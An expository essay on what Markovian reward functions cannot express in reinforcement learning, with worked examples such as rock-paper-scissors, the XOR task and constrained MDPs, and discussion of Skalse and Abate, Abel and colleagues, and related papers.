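# What Markovian reward functions cannot express in reinforcement learning

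## Reward functions, policies and what it means to express a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Designers use the reward to express the goal, for example by giving a point for winning a game or a small penalty for every second a robot takes to cross a room. Much of the field assumes Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward covers everything we mean by goals.

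Some goals cannot be expressed with a standard reward function, which scores each move as it comes. Suppose a designer wants an agent to play rock-paper-scissors by choosing each move with equal probability, against an opponent that is part of the environment and does not adapt. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no standard reward function makes this the agent's single best policy. If the moves earn different amounts on average, always playing the highest-earning move beats mixing them equally. If all three earn the same, mixing only ties with always playing one move.

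### The parts of the problem

An environment consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a distribution over starting states. It contains no reward. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) separates the environment from the objective to compare different kinds of objective in the same environment.

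A stationary policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state. Policies can also depend on the whole history, but common algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring, produce only stationary ones. Considering only stationary policies does not weaken the negative results, because if no reward function yields a certain ranking of them, none can yield that ranking with history-dependent policies added.

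A Markovian reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to the latest transition, which consists of the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Nothing earlier affects the number. So if an agent gets a bonus for opening a door only when it has already rung the bell, the reward is not Markovian unless the state records whether the bell has rung. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, small automata that track progress on a task, as supplying just enough memory of this kind.

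The discount factor γ is a number below 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay. The return of a trajectory, that is, of one complete run of states and actions, is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the rewards 2, −1, 0 and 4 give a return of 2 − 0.9 + 0 + 2.916, or about 4.02. The policy value J(π) is the expected return of policy π from the start, averaged over randomness in the environment and in the policy's actions.

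Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language: a reward of 7 has no meaning until we know which behaviour it leads the agent to prefer. Adding 5 to every reward raises the value of every policy by 5/(1 − γ) without changing their ranking. Doubling every reward also preserves the ranking. Two different reward functions express the same task if they rank all policies the same way.

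The discount can depend on the transition, so that some transitions reduce the weight of future rewards more than others. Several attempts to derive rewards from axioms about rational preference allow this, including those by Silviu Pitis in 2019 and Michael Bowling and colleagues in 2023. Rewards can express more under a discount of this kind. Skalse and Abate, and Subramani and colleagues, use a constant γ, as do most practitioners.

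### A policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure

One piece of algebra does most of the work in the impossibility proofs. The occupancy measure m(π) of a policy is a vector with one entry for each possible transition x:

m(π)[x] = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the transition at step t is x)

Each entry is the expected number of times the policy makes the corresponding transition, with a transition at step t weighted by γᵗ. Since one transition happens at each step, the entries add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

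To get from here to the policy value, take the expected reward at step t. It is the sum, over all transitions x, of the probability of x at that step times R(x). Discounting and adding up the steps gives

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₓ P(the transition at step t is x) · R(x).

There are finitely many transitions and γ is below 1, so we may swap the two sums:

J(π) = Σₓ R(x) · Σₜ γᵗ P(the transition at step t is x) = Σₓ R(x) · m(π)[x].

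In vector notation, J(π) = R · m(π). The environment, the discount and the policy determine m(π). The designer controls only R, a list of fixed weights, one per transition.

Policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every Markovian reward function, so a designer cannot make one better than the other. If one policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of two others, say 30% of one and 70% of the other, then its value is the same weighted average of their values, so a designer cannot make it better than both or worse than both.

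The identity also gives a way to test whether a reward function can express a task. The demand that π₁ should beat π₂ becomes the inequality R · (m(π₁) − m(π₂)) > 0, which is linear in the unknown rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) collects these inequalities into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with fast solvers. The solver either finds a reward function that meets all the demands or establishes that none exists. The paper proves that this takes polynomial time in a known finite environment. However, the list of demands can be very long. Ten states with three actions each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies to rank.

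Value is linear in the occupancy measure, but generally not in the probabilities with which the policy chooses actions. Suppose an agent chooses to move to a second state with probability p, takes a rewarded action there with probability q, and earns 1 for it before the run ends. The value is γpq, which becomes the quadratic γp² when p = q. Value is still linear in occupancy, because the occupancy of the rewarded transition is itself γpq and the reward function only multiplies it by a weight. The nonlinearity comes from how occupancy depends on the action probabilities in this environment.

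### One state, two actions

The smallest interesting environment has a single state and two actions, a and b, each of which leads back to the same state. A stationary policy is then just a number p, the probability of choosing a. The discounted count of a is p/(1 − γ) and that of b is (1 − p)/(1 − γ), so

J(p) = [p · R(a) + (1 − p) · R(b)] / (1 − γ).

If γ = 0.9, R(a) = 3 and R(b) = 1, then J(p) = 10 + 20p, so always choosing b is worth 10, an even mix 20, and always choosing a 30. Other rewards can change the slope and intercept, but J is always linear in p. The best p is therefore 1 if R(a) is larger than R(b) and 0 if it is smaller. If the two rewards are equal, every p is equally good.

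Markovian rewards can therefore produce exactly three rankings of the numbers between 0 and 1: more a is better, less a is better, or it makes no difference. "Choose a about half the time" would need a value curve that peaks at 0.5. "Choose a at least 30% of the time, with no preference beyond that" would need a curve that rises and then goes flat. Changing γ can't produce either curve, because it only changes the slope of a straight line.

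A transition-dependent discount does not rescue these tasks either. Let γₐ be the discount after a and γ_b the discount after b. The value then satisfies J = p(R(a) + γₐJ) + (1 − p)(R(b) + γ_bJ), and solving for J gives

J(p) = [p · R(a) + (1 − p) · R(b)] / [1 − p · γₐ − (1 − p) · γ_b].

The graph can now be curved, but a ratio of two linear functions with a positive denominator always increases, always decreases or stays constant. The three possible rankings are therefore the same as before.

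Rock-paper-scissors is this example with a third action. The value of the even mix is the average of the values of always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors, so it is at least as large as each of them only when all three are equal.

### What "express" can mean

Whether a reward function expresses a task depends on how we define a task. The literature has at least four definitions, and the same goal can be expressible under one but not another.

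The least demanding definition identifies a task with one desired policy and requires only that this policy be optimal. Skalse and Abate show that this is always possible for deterministic stationary policies: give a reward of 0 when the agent takes the action the desired policy would take, and −1 when it takes any other. Following the policy then earns a total of 0, and any deviation makes the total negative. They conclude that the question is "rather trivial" under this definition. The construction is arguably not much use to a designer, who has to know the right action in every state before writing down the reward and so has little need for reinforcement learning to find it.

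Under a stricter version, the desired policy must be the only optimum, and for some policies no Markovian reward function can achieve this. Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies can be the optimal set exactly when it can be defined by giving each state a non-empty list of permitted actions and including every policy that takes only permitted actions. An even mix of rock, paper and scissors therefore cannot be the only optimum, because it is optimal only if all three actions are permitted, and then every other mix of them is optimal too. Abel and colleagues give another exception, in which the desired policy differs from a rival only in a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies have the same occupancy measure, so they always tie. This exception matters little, since nobody could tell the two policies apart by watching them.

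Abel and colleagues then widen the target from one policy to a set of acceptable policies. The designer divides the deterministic policies into good and bad, and the reward function must give every good policy a higher value than every bad one. The strict standard also requires all the good policies to share the optimal value, while the loose standard lets their values differ. Take two states that the agent visits in turn whatever it does, with two actions a and b in each, and call every policy acceptable except the one that chooses b in both. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b gives about 10 for choosing a in both states, 5.3 for choosing it only in the first, 4.7 for choosing it only in the second, and 0 for never choosing it. This meets the loose standard, but no reward function can meet the strict one. If "a in both" ties with "a only in the first", the choice in the second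 state makes no difference to value, and if it also ties with "a only in the second", neither does the choice in the first, so the forbidden policy ties with the rest. When Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, they found many that met the loose standard but not the strict one.

A more demanding answer is a policy order, a ranking of all policies from worse to better with ties allowed. The reward function expresses the task if policy values reproduce the ranking. Skalse and Abate, like Subramani and colleagues, mostly use this standard, and they rank all stationary policies, including those that randomise. Abel and colleagues use a weaker standard, in which rankings cover only deterministic policies and may be partial, leaving some pairs uncompared.

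Finally, a task can be a ranking of trajectories instead of policies. Abel and colleagues consider rankings of trajectories of a fixed length, which can capture instructions such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty. A reward function that ranks trajectories correctly can still rank policies incorrectly, because a policy's value is an average over the trajectories it might produce. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 5 and 8. A policy that always gets 5 ranks above one that gets 0 or 8 with equal probability, which averages 4. If the top return is 12 instead of 8, the trajectories keep their order, but the second policy now averages 6 and ranks above the first.

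Skalse and Abate argue for ranking every policy, even though the agent will follow only one, because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment. A robot's learning algorithm will return some imperfect policy, and a reward function that has the right optimum but misranks the other policies may steer training towards the wrong imperfect one. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task specifies only that the best policy reaches the goal quickly, it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stands still at the start, and most of us care about that difference. Subramani and colleagues add that a ranking contains all the information in a division of policies into good and bad, so any difference in expressive power that the division reveals will also show up in rankings.

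There is also a good case against so strict a standard. A full ranking fails if a single pair of policies is out of place, even a pair that training would never produce. In the two-action environment, no Markovian reward can rank "always a" first, "always b" second and every mixture below both, because a line that is highest at p = 1 is lowest at p = 0. Yet a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b makes "always a" optimal and pushes training towards it from any starting point, and it is hard to see what the designer has lost. Few people have an opinion on every pair of policies, which is a reason to prefer the partial rankings of Abel and colleagues. It is also unclear how much harm the nearest available reward function would do when none matches the ranking, which Skalse and Abate list as a question for future work.

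Some impossibility results therefore restrict a designer more than others. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mix can be optimal but never the only optimum. This limit affects a designer who wants the agent to mix evenly, even if the designer doesn't rank any other policies. A result that holds only for full rankings is less restrictive, because some reward function may still have the desired policy as its optimum.

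### One environment or all of them

A reward function may express a task in one environment but not in another with the same states and actions. Skalse and Abate call an ordinary reward function contingently equivalent to a task if it ranks the policies correctly for one set of transition probabilities, and robustly equivalent if it does so for every set. They introduce the terms for tasks that concern what an agent could do, but the distinction applies to any task.

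Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. In their example, a coin flip sends the agent from the start to state 1 or state 2, and the task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In one environment, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch", so an agent that performs the task settles in state 1. A reward of 1 for being in state 1 and −1 for being in state 2 expresses the task. In the other environment, the two actions swap effects and the agent settles in state 2, so the rewards have to swap as well, and no single assignment of rewards to states works in both environments.

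The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state, and the example depends on this assumption. If the reward can depend on the action, a reward of 0 for the prescribed actions and −1 for the others works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that similar cases exist for rewards on actions and transitions. Tasks are harder to express when the right action changes with the environment, as in "always be able to return to the start". A reward function that rewards the right actions in one environment will then reward wrong ones in another.

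When Subramani and colleagues write that one way of stating objectives can express another in all environments, they mean that each environment has some suitable specification, and the rewards and discount can differ from one environment to the next. Readers could mistake this for the much stronger claim that one reward function works in every environment.

The central theorem of Abel and colleagues is that, for some pairs of an environment and a task, no Markovian reward function expresses the task. Abel and Ho informally restate this as the claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no such function can express. That is too strong, as the two-action environment shows. Its only deterministic policies are "always a" and "always b", and a suitable reward can make either one the sole optimum or make the two tie, which covers every possible set of acceptable policies.

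The all-environments standard should count for more when the designer knows less about the environment. Skalse and Abate argue that it should count for a lot, because the point of reinforcement learning is to state a task and let the agent handle an environment that nobody has mapped. A designer who has to work out by hand which states allow a return to the start before writing the reward has done much of the agent's job. For a board game, or a factory cell that never changes, the transition probabilities are available in advance, and a reward that works in that one environment is enough. Such a reward may not be enough for a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a real building, because the two environments differ in ways that its designer has not listed.

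## Acting consistently: always moving in the same direction

Suppose a designer wants a robot to cross an open floor in a straight line and does not care which way it goes. Abel and colleagues use this task as a simple example of what Markovian rewards cannot express. The floor is a grid, the state is the robot's current cell, and the four acceptable policies are always moving up, always moving down, always moving left and always moving right.

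Suppose the robot starts each run in a random cell, and some reward function makes all four policies optimal. With a Markovian reward, some policy is best from every cell at once, so a policy can be optimal on average over the starting cells only if it is optimal from each of them. Since each of the four policies always moves in one direction, all four moves are optimal in every cell. A robot that turns at every step then scores as highly as one that never turns. The designer wants moving right in one cell to be good only if the robot also moves right in the others, but a Markovian reward cannot impose that condition because it scores each move separately.

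The designer could pick a direction and penalise every other move. This has no drawback if the four directions are interchangeable, but it is a problem if one of them turns out to be slow or blocked and the designer wanted the robot to discover that and choose another.

### The "exclusive or" task

For their proof, Abel and colleagues use a smaller task, which they compare to the logical function "exclusive or" (XOR), true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The environment has two states, and the agent alternates between them whatever it does. In each state it chooses action 1 or action 2. Write π₁₂ for the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and V₁₂ for its value. The task is to use different actions in the two states, so π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable while π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not. (Swapping the names of the two actions in the second state turns this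 into "use the same action in both", which is the straight-line task in miniature.)

The agent is in the first state at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the discount weights of those steps add up to 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²). It is in the second state at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, whose weights add up to γ/(1 − γ²). Let R₁(i) be the reward for action i in the first state and R₂(j) the reward for action j in the second. Then

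Vᵢⱼ = [R₁(i) + γR₂(j)] / (1 − γ²).

The value is a sum of two parts. One depends only on the choice in the first state and the other only on the choice in the second. Adding up the values of the two acceptable policies gives

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = [R₁(1) + R₁(2) + γR₂(1) + γR₂(2)] / (1 − γ²) = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left sum would be larger than the right. The sums are equal, so no reward function can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones.

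Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reward is 1 for action 1 in the first state and for action 2 in the second, and 0 for everything else. Then V₁₂ = 10, V₁₁ is about 5.3, V₂₂ is about 4.7 and V₂₁ = 0, so V₁₂ + V₂₁ and V₁₁ + V₂₂ both equal 10. This reward makes one acceptable policy the best of the four and the other the worst.

The equation holds for every γ, so changing the discount factor doesn't help. It also holds if we cut each run off after two steps and compare returns instead of policy values. Abel and colleagues use this to show that Markovian reward functions can't express some rankings of trajectories either.

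### Changing one action at a time

Both tasks fail for a more general reason, which follows from the standard policy-improvement theorem. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state improves it without lowering the value from any state. Repeating such changes leads to an optimal policy.

Suppose a reward function gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. If we start from an acceptable policy and improve it one state at a time until it is optimal, each new policy is at least as good as the first, so it must also be acceptable. If two acceptable policies lead to different optimal policies, we can change one optimal policy into the other one state at a time, and the policies in between are also optimal because every action we swap in is optimal. Abel and colleagues therefore conclude that a reward function can pick out a set of policies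 only if we can get from any member to any other by changing one action at a time without leaving the set.

The XOR task fails this test. π₁₂ and π₂₁ differ in both states, and the only policies between them are π₁₁ and π₂₂, which are both unacceptable. The task of always moving in the same direction fails too, because its four acceptable policies differ from each other in every cell. The argument doesn't depend on where the actions lead, so, as Abel and colleagues say, no Markovian reward function can express the XOR task even if the designer may choose the transition probabilities. Letting the discount depend on the transition doesn't help either, because the policy-improvement theorem still holds as long as every discount is below 1.

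The set {π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁} passes the test, since π₁₁ lies one change away from each of the others. This is the earlier example of a task that meets the loose standard, which Abel and colleagues call range realisation, but not the strict one, which they call equal realisation. The XOR equation shows why in one line:

V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁ − V₁₁.

A tie among the other three forces V₂₂ to tie as well, but raising V₁₁ above V₁₂ and V₂₁ puts V₂₂ below all three.

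The environment has four deterministic policies, which form 15 non-empty sets. Markovian rewards can express 9 of these sets under equal realisation and 13 under range realisation. The two sets they cannot express under either are {π₁₂, π₂₁} and {π₁₁, π₂₂}.

A designer can do better with several reward functions. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) sets a minimum for each reward's total and counts a policy as acceptable if it meets every minimum. For the XOR task, let action 1 earn 0 on both rewards, and let action 2 earn 1 on the first and −1 on the second. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 0 and 0 for π₁₁, about 4.7 and −4.7 for π₁₂, about 5.3 and −5.3 for π₂₁, and 10 and −10 for π₂₂. If the minimums are 2 for the first total and −8 for the second, only the two acceptable policies, π₁₂ and π₂₁, meet both.

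Miura proves that this works for any list of deterministic policies, as long as no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one. It never requires more rewards than there are bad policies. With only one reward and one minimum, the condition is stricter: no weighted average of the good occupancy measures may equal a weighted average of the bad ones. The XOR task violates this condition because its two good occupancy measures have the same average as its two bad ones.

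However, a policy that the designer may not want also meets the two minimums. An agent that flips a coin to choose each action totals 5 and −5, so it passes even though it repeats its previous action half the time. No choice of rewards and minimums can exclude this agent while accepting π₁₂ and π₂₁, because its occupancy measure is the average of theirs. Miura's result for deterministic policies covers only the policies on the designer's list, which doesn't include the coin-flipping policy.

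### Finding a reward function or proving that none exists

For sets of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues give a shorter version of the linear program from the previous section. Their algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state, because including every unacceptable policy could require far too many constraints.

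The algorithm lists the fringe and computes the occupancy measure of each acceptable and fringe policy. It then requires all acceptable policies to have the same value and every fringe policy's value to be lower by at least ε. The solver finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. The rewards need upper and lower limits because doubling them all would double ε. If the largest ε is positive, the rewards express the task; otherwise, no Markovian reward function does.

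The fringe is enough because of the policy-improvement theorem. Suppose every acceptable policy beats every fringe policy. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, we could reach it by improving an acceptable policy step by step. But the first step out of the acceptable set would land on a fringe policy, which is worse than the acceptable policy before it, so that step would not be an improvement. The optimal policy is therefore acceptable. Now suppose we improve any unacceptable policy step by step until it is optimal. The policy we reach just before entering the acceptable set is a fringe policy, and it is at least as good as the one we started from. Every acceptable policy beats that fringe policy, so it also beats the unacceptable policy we started from.

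This saves a lot of work. On a three-by-three grid with four directions, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies. Each of the four straight-line policies has 9 × 3 = 27 neighbours, so the fringe contains only 108 policies. In general, the size of the fringe is at most the number of acceptable policies times the number of states times the number of alternative actions. Abel and colleagues omit the number of states from their published bound, but the algorithm still runs in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the number of acceptable policies.

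For the XOR task, the fringe consists of π₁₁ and π₂₂. The program requires V₁₂ = V₂₁, V₁₁ + ε ≤ V₁₂ and V₂₂ + ε ≤ V₁₂. Adding the two inequalities gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ 2V₁₂. Since V₁₂ = V₂₁, the right-hand side equals V₁₂ + V₂₁, which equals V₁₁ + V₂₂, so ε cannot be positive. The solver finds a maximum margin of 0, and the algorithm reports that no reward function exists.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that a designer can use such a report as a sign that the state may leave out something the task depends on. The straight-line task depends on the robot's direction so far, which its current cell does not record.

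The method extends to several environments with the same states and actions. The designer puts the constraints from all of them into one linear program, which finds a single reward function that works in every environment if one exists. Such a function may not exist, as the earlier coin-flip example showed for rewards that depend only on the state.

All of this assumes that a reward can be any number. Designers often prefer a few simple values, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which makes the problem much harder. Abel and colleagues consider rewards of 0 or 1 that depend only on the next state, and ask whether any such reward function satisfies a given list of comparisons between policies. They prove that this question is NP-hard, so no known algorithm always answers it in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

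The proof turns an NP-hard logic puzzle into a reward-design problem. The puzzle is to make each of several variables true or false so that a list of conditions such as "x or y or z" is satisfied. In the reward problem, each variable gets two final states, one for "x" and one for "not x", and an action that leads to each with probability ½. The designer demands that this action beat an action worth 0 and lose to an action worth 1. One of the two states must then have reward 1 and the other reward 0, which amounts to making x true or false. For the condition "x or y or z", the designer also demands that an action leading to the states for x, y and z with equal probability beat the action worth 0, which happens only if at least one of the three states has reward 1. Anyone who could quickly find the rewards could therefore quickly solve the puzzle.

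This result is about the worst case. With ten states there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the next state, and a computer can try them all.

### How often random tasks fail

Abel and colleagues tested whether the XOR task is a rare exception by drawing sets of acceptable policies at random and running the algorithm on each set. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed from each other. They drew 200 sets for every point on their graphs. Except for the feature being varied, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and one randomly chosen set of transition probabilities.

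In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the sets grew. It also fell as the acceptable policies became more spread out, which Abel and colleagues call perhaps the most striking trend. To control the spread, they started from one random policy and made others by flipping a weighted coin in each state and replacing the action there with a random one if the coin came up heads. The more likely the coin was to come up heads, the more the policies tended to differ.

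The earlier argument predicts this trend. Suppose two acceptable policies differ in all four states and both visit all four. If both policies are optimal, then both of their actions are optimal in every state, so all 2⁴ = 16 policies that combine these actions are optimal too. A set that contains the two original policies but leaves out any of the other 14 is therefore inexpressible under equal realisation. If the two policies differ in only one state, combining their actions produces no new policies.

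Abel and colleagues take the results as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived corner cases. That seems right, but the experiment gives little idea of how often a real designer would run into one, because a random set of policies is a strange task. People usually want sets with some pattern, like "never enter the fire", and a reward function can often express such a pattern by penalising particular moves. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

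Another experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward function designed by the algorithm. It used the four-by-three grid from the previous section, with its goal, fire and single wall. The agent slipped to one side or the other of its chosen direction with a total probability of 0.35. The task had two acceptable policies, both very cautious. Under either policy, an agent next to the fire keeps choosing a move at right angles to the direction of progress until a slip carries it forward.

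One group of agents trained with Q-learning on the designed rewards, and the other on the usual rewards of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. Each run lasted 250 episodes of 10 steps, and Abel and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. After every episode, they measured how closely the agent's policy matched the nearer of the two acceptable ones. The agents with designed rewards quickly learned an acceptable policy, while those with the usual rewards levelled off slightly below a perfect match.

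The experiment shows that, in one small environment, an ordinary learning algorithm can use the rewards that the linear program produces. It doesn't show that the designed rewards are better, because it measured how well each agent matched the two cautious policies, and only the designed rewards targeted those policies. Abel and colleagues make the same point, adding that the two reward functions convey different objectives.

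### Goals defined by behaviour

So far a task has been a set of acceptable policies, which is a description of behaviour. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) object that this definition can lead to odd conclusions. Their example is the earlier pair of policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so preferring one to the other depends on events that cannot happen. They also cite John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and argue that if the goal is already a policy, the agent has little left to compute.

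They propose defining a goal as a preference between histories, or between probability distributions over histories, without reference to any particular environment. Two policies that produce the same distribution of histories are then equally good by definition, which rules out the unreachable-state example. Miura also excludes such cases, calling a task inconsistent if it treats policies with the same occupancy measure differently.

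The objection does not apply to the XOR task. All four of its policies visit both states and produce different histories, and a person can want the two actions to alternate without having any policy in mind. Bowling and colleagues agree that the task is a real counterexample to Markovian rewards in the original states, and trace it to one of their axioms about how preferences may depend on the past. They add that a follow-up paper, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, resolves it by constructing a richer state.

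Whether a Markovian reward can make the robot move in a straight line depends on the version of the task. Suppose the robot always starts in the middle of the grid and its moves never fail. The four straight paths then share only the starting cell. The designer can give 0 for any move from the starting cell and for continuing outwards along each path, and −1 for every other move. A robot that maximises this reward will go straight in one of the four directions, as the designer wanted. Some unacceptable policies still tie with the acceptable ones, but each differs from an acceptable policy only in cells the robot never enters, so this is the harmless kind of failure.

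A Markov reward function again fails to express the task if the start is random, as in the argument at the beginning of this section, or if the robot can slip sideways. With slips, a robot that always goes right and a robot that always goes up can drift into the same cells. If both policies are optimal, both moves are optimal in those cells, so a robot that turns there does equally well.

In a summary of their work for DeepMind's website, Abel and colleagues give a version of the task that needs neither a random start nor slips. A robot has to go all the way around an obstacle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Both routes pass through every cell of the ring, so if both are optimal, both directions are optimal in every cell. A robot that shuttles back and forth between two neighbouring cells then does as well as one that completes the circuit.

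## Putting one goal first: constraints, priorities and worst-case guarantees

Many goals have several parts. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) gives the examples of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive, and a self-driving car that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort. A designer can write a separate Markovian reward for each part, but then needs a rule for combining them.

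Let J₁, J₂, …, Jₖ be a policy's values under k rewards R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ, all with the same discount. Skalse and Abate consider four rules for ranking policies:

- Lexicographic priority: rank policies by J₁, use J₂ only to break exact ties in J₁, use J₃ only to break any ties that remain, and so on.
- Maximising the minimum: rank policies by the smallest of their k values, which guards against doing very badly on any one reward.
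- Counting thresholds: set a threshold for each reward and rank policies by how many thresholds they reach. (The printed definition has its inequality the wrong way round.)
- Maximising above a floor: set a floor for J₁. Among policies that reach the floor, a higher J₂ is better. Policies that miss it rank below all of these, in order of J₁.

An environment with a main reward and floors on other rewards is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP.

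### A floor in the two-action environment

In the earlier environment with one state and two actions, action a earns one unit of R₁ and action b earns one unit of R₂. If we multiply both values by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and 1, a policy that chooses a with probability p has J₁ = p and J₂ = 1 − p.

If J₁ must be at least 0.5, the allowed policies are those with p ≥ 0.5, and J₂ is highest among them at p = 0.5. The even mix is therefore the only optimal policy. But the first section showed that no Markovian reward can make an even mix the only optimal policy.

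Maximising the minimum fails in the same way, because the smaller of p and 1 − p peaks at 0.5. Counting how many rewards reach their thresholds also fails. With a threshold of 0.3 for each reward, every p from 0.3 to 0.7 reaches both, and no linear function of p is maximised on exactly that interval. A Markovian reward can express lexicographic priority here, but only because two policies that tie on J₁ also tie on J₂, so the second reward never affects the ranking.

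To explain these failures intuitively, Skalse and Abate say that the agent's best choice may depend on how much of each reward it has already collected, whereas a Markovian reward always has a stationary optimal policy. This explanation doesn't fit the rules as they define them, because all four depend only on expected values, and every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary one. Szepesvári goes through the standard proof, in which the stationary policy chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of the current state's occupancy.

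The agent therefore doesn't need memory, but a stationary agent needs randomness, because the only deterministic stationary policy that reaches the floor is "always a", which earns nothing on R₂. Memory can partly replace randomness. With γ = 0.9, alternating between a and b, starting with a, gives J₁ ≈ 0.526 and J₂ ≈ 0.474.

A floor can also make the best policy depend on where runs start. An example of Szepesvári's has two states, left and right, and only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both rewards. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. The constrained reward must average at least 0 across runs. If every run starts on the left, the agent must always stay. If 20% of runs start on the right, the constrained reward earned there offsets some of the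 −1s, and the best policy moves right in 25% of the runs that start on the left. With an ordinary reward, at least one policy is best from every starting state.

### Only weighted sums are expressible

Skalse and Abate prove that if a ranking of policies depends only on J₁, …, Jₖ and some Markovian reward R expresses it, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ with fixed weights also expresses it. Every such sum is itself a Markovian reward, so the rankings of this kind that a single reward can express are exactly those given by a weighted sum.

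The proof uses the identity J = R · m, where m is a policy's occupancy measure and J is its value under R. Two policies with the same J₁, …, Jₖ tie in the ranking, so they must also have the same J. Let v be a linear combination of differences between occupancy measures, chosen so that shifting an occupancy measure along v leaves J₁, …, Jₖ unchanged. If we start from a policy that gives every action a positive probability and shift its occupancy measure along v by a small enough amount, the result is still the occupancy measure of some policy. The two policies have the same J, so R · v = 0.

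So R gives zero in every direction in which R₁, …, Rₖ all give zero. By a standard fact of linear algebra, R must then act on these directions as a weighted sum of R₁, …, Rₖ. It follows that J = w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the ranking. (Skalse and Abate start from an arbitrary policy, which doesn't quite work, because deterministic policies lie on the boundary of the set of occupancy measures. The proof only needs one policy in the interior.)

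The paper's corollaries show that a single reward cannot express any of the four rules except in degenerate cases, where the rule reduces to something simpler.

| Rule | Degenerate case | Reward that then works |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic priority | Each reward either makes all policies tie, or ranks them in the same or the opposite order as the others | The highest-priority reward that doesn't make all policies tie |
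| Maximising the minimum | One reward has the lowest value under every policy | That reward |
| Counting thresholds | For each threshold, either all policies reach it or none do | Any constant |
| Maximising above a floor | All policies reach the floor | R₂ |
| Maximising above a floor | No policy reaches the floor | R₁ |
| Maximising above a floor | R₁ and R₂ rank policies identically | Either one |

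A Markovian reward can sometimes express the rule of maximising the minimum even when neither value is the lower one for every policy. In the two-action environment, suppose J₁ = p and J₂ = 2p − 0.5. J₂ is lower when p < 0.5 and J₁ is lower when p > 0.5, but both rise with p, so the smaller of the two does too, and R₁ expresses the rule.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a result that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the comparison, each reward corresponds to a member and each trajectory to an outcome. The even mix corresponds to tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets an indivisible prize. A group that prefers the coin toss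 to giving the prize outright to either person violates Harsanyi's conditions.

The theorem on rewards makes weaker assumptions than Harsanyi's. Harsanyi assumes finitely many outcomes, but there can be uncountably many trajectories. His indifference condition also covers all lotteries over outcomes, not just those that some policy can produce in the given environment. Skalse and Abate point out that Harsanyi's theorem fails in general under the weaker assumptions, so they needed a separate proof. Their theorem concerns only what a single reward can express. Unlike Harsanyi's, which is an argument about how a group should weigh its members' interests, it gives no reason to think that a weighted sum is the right rule.

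### Does a large enough penalty work?

A common reply is that designers can build constraints into the reward. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020), this is typically possible, but explicit constraints are often much easier to specify.

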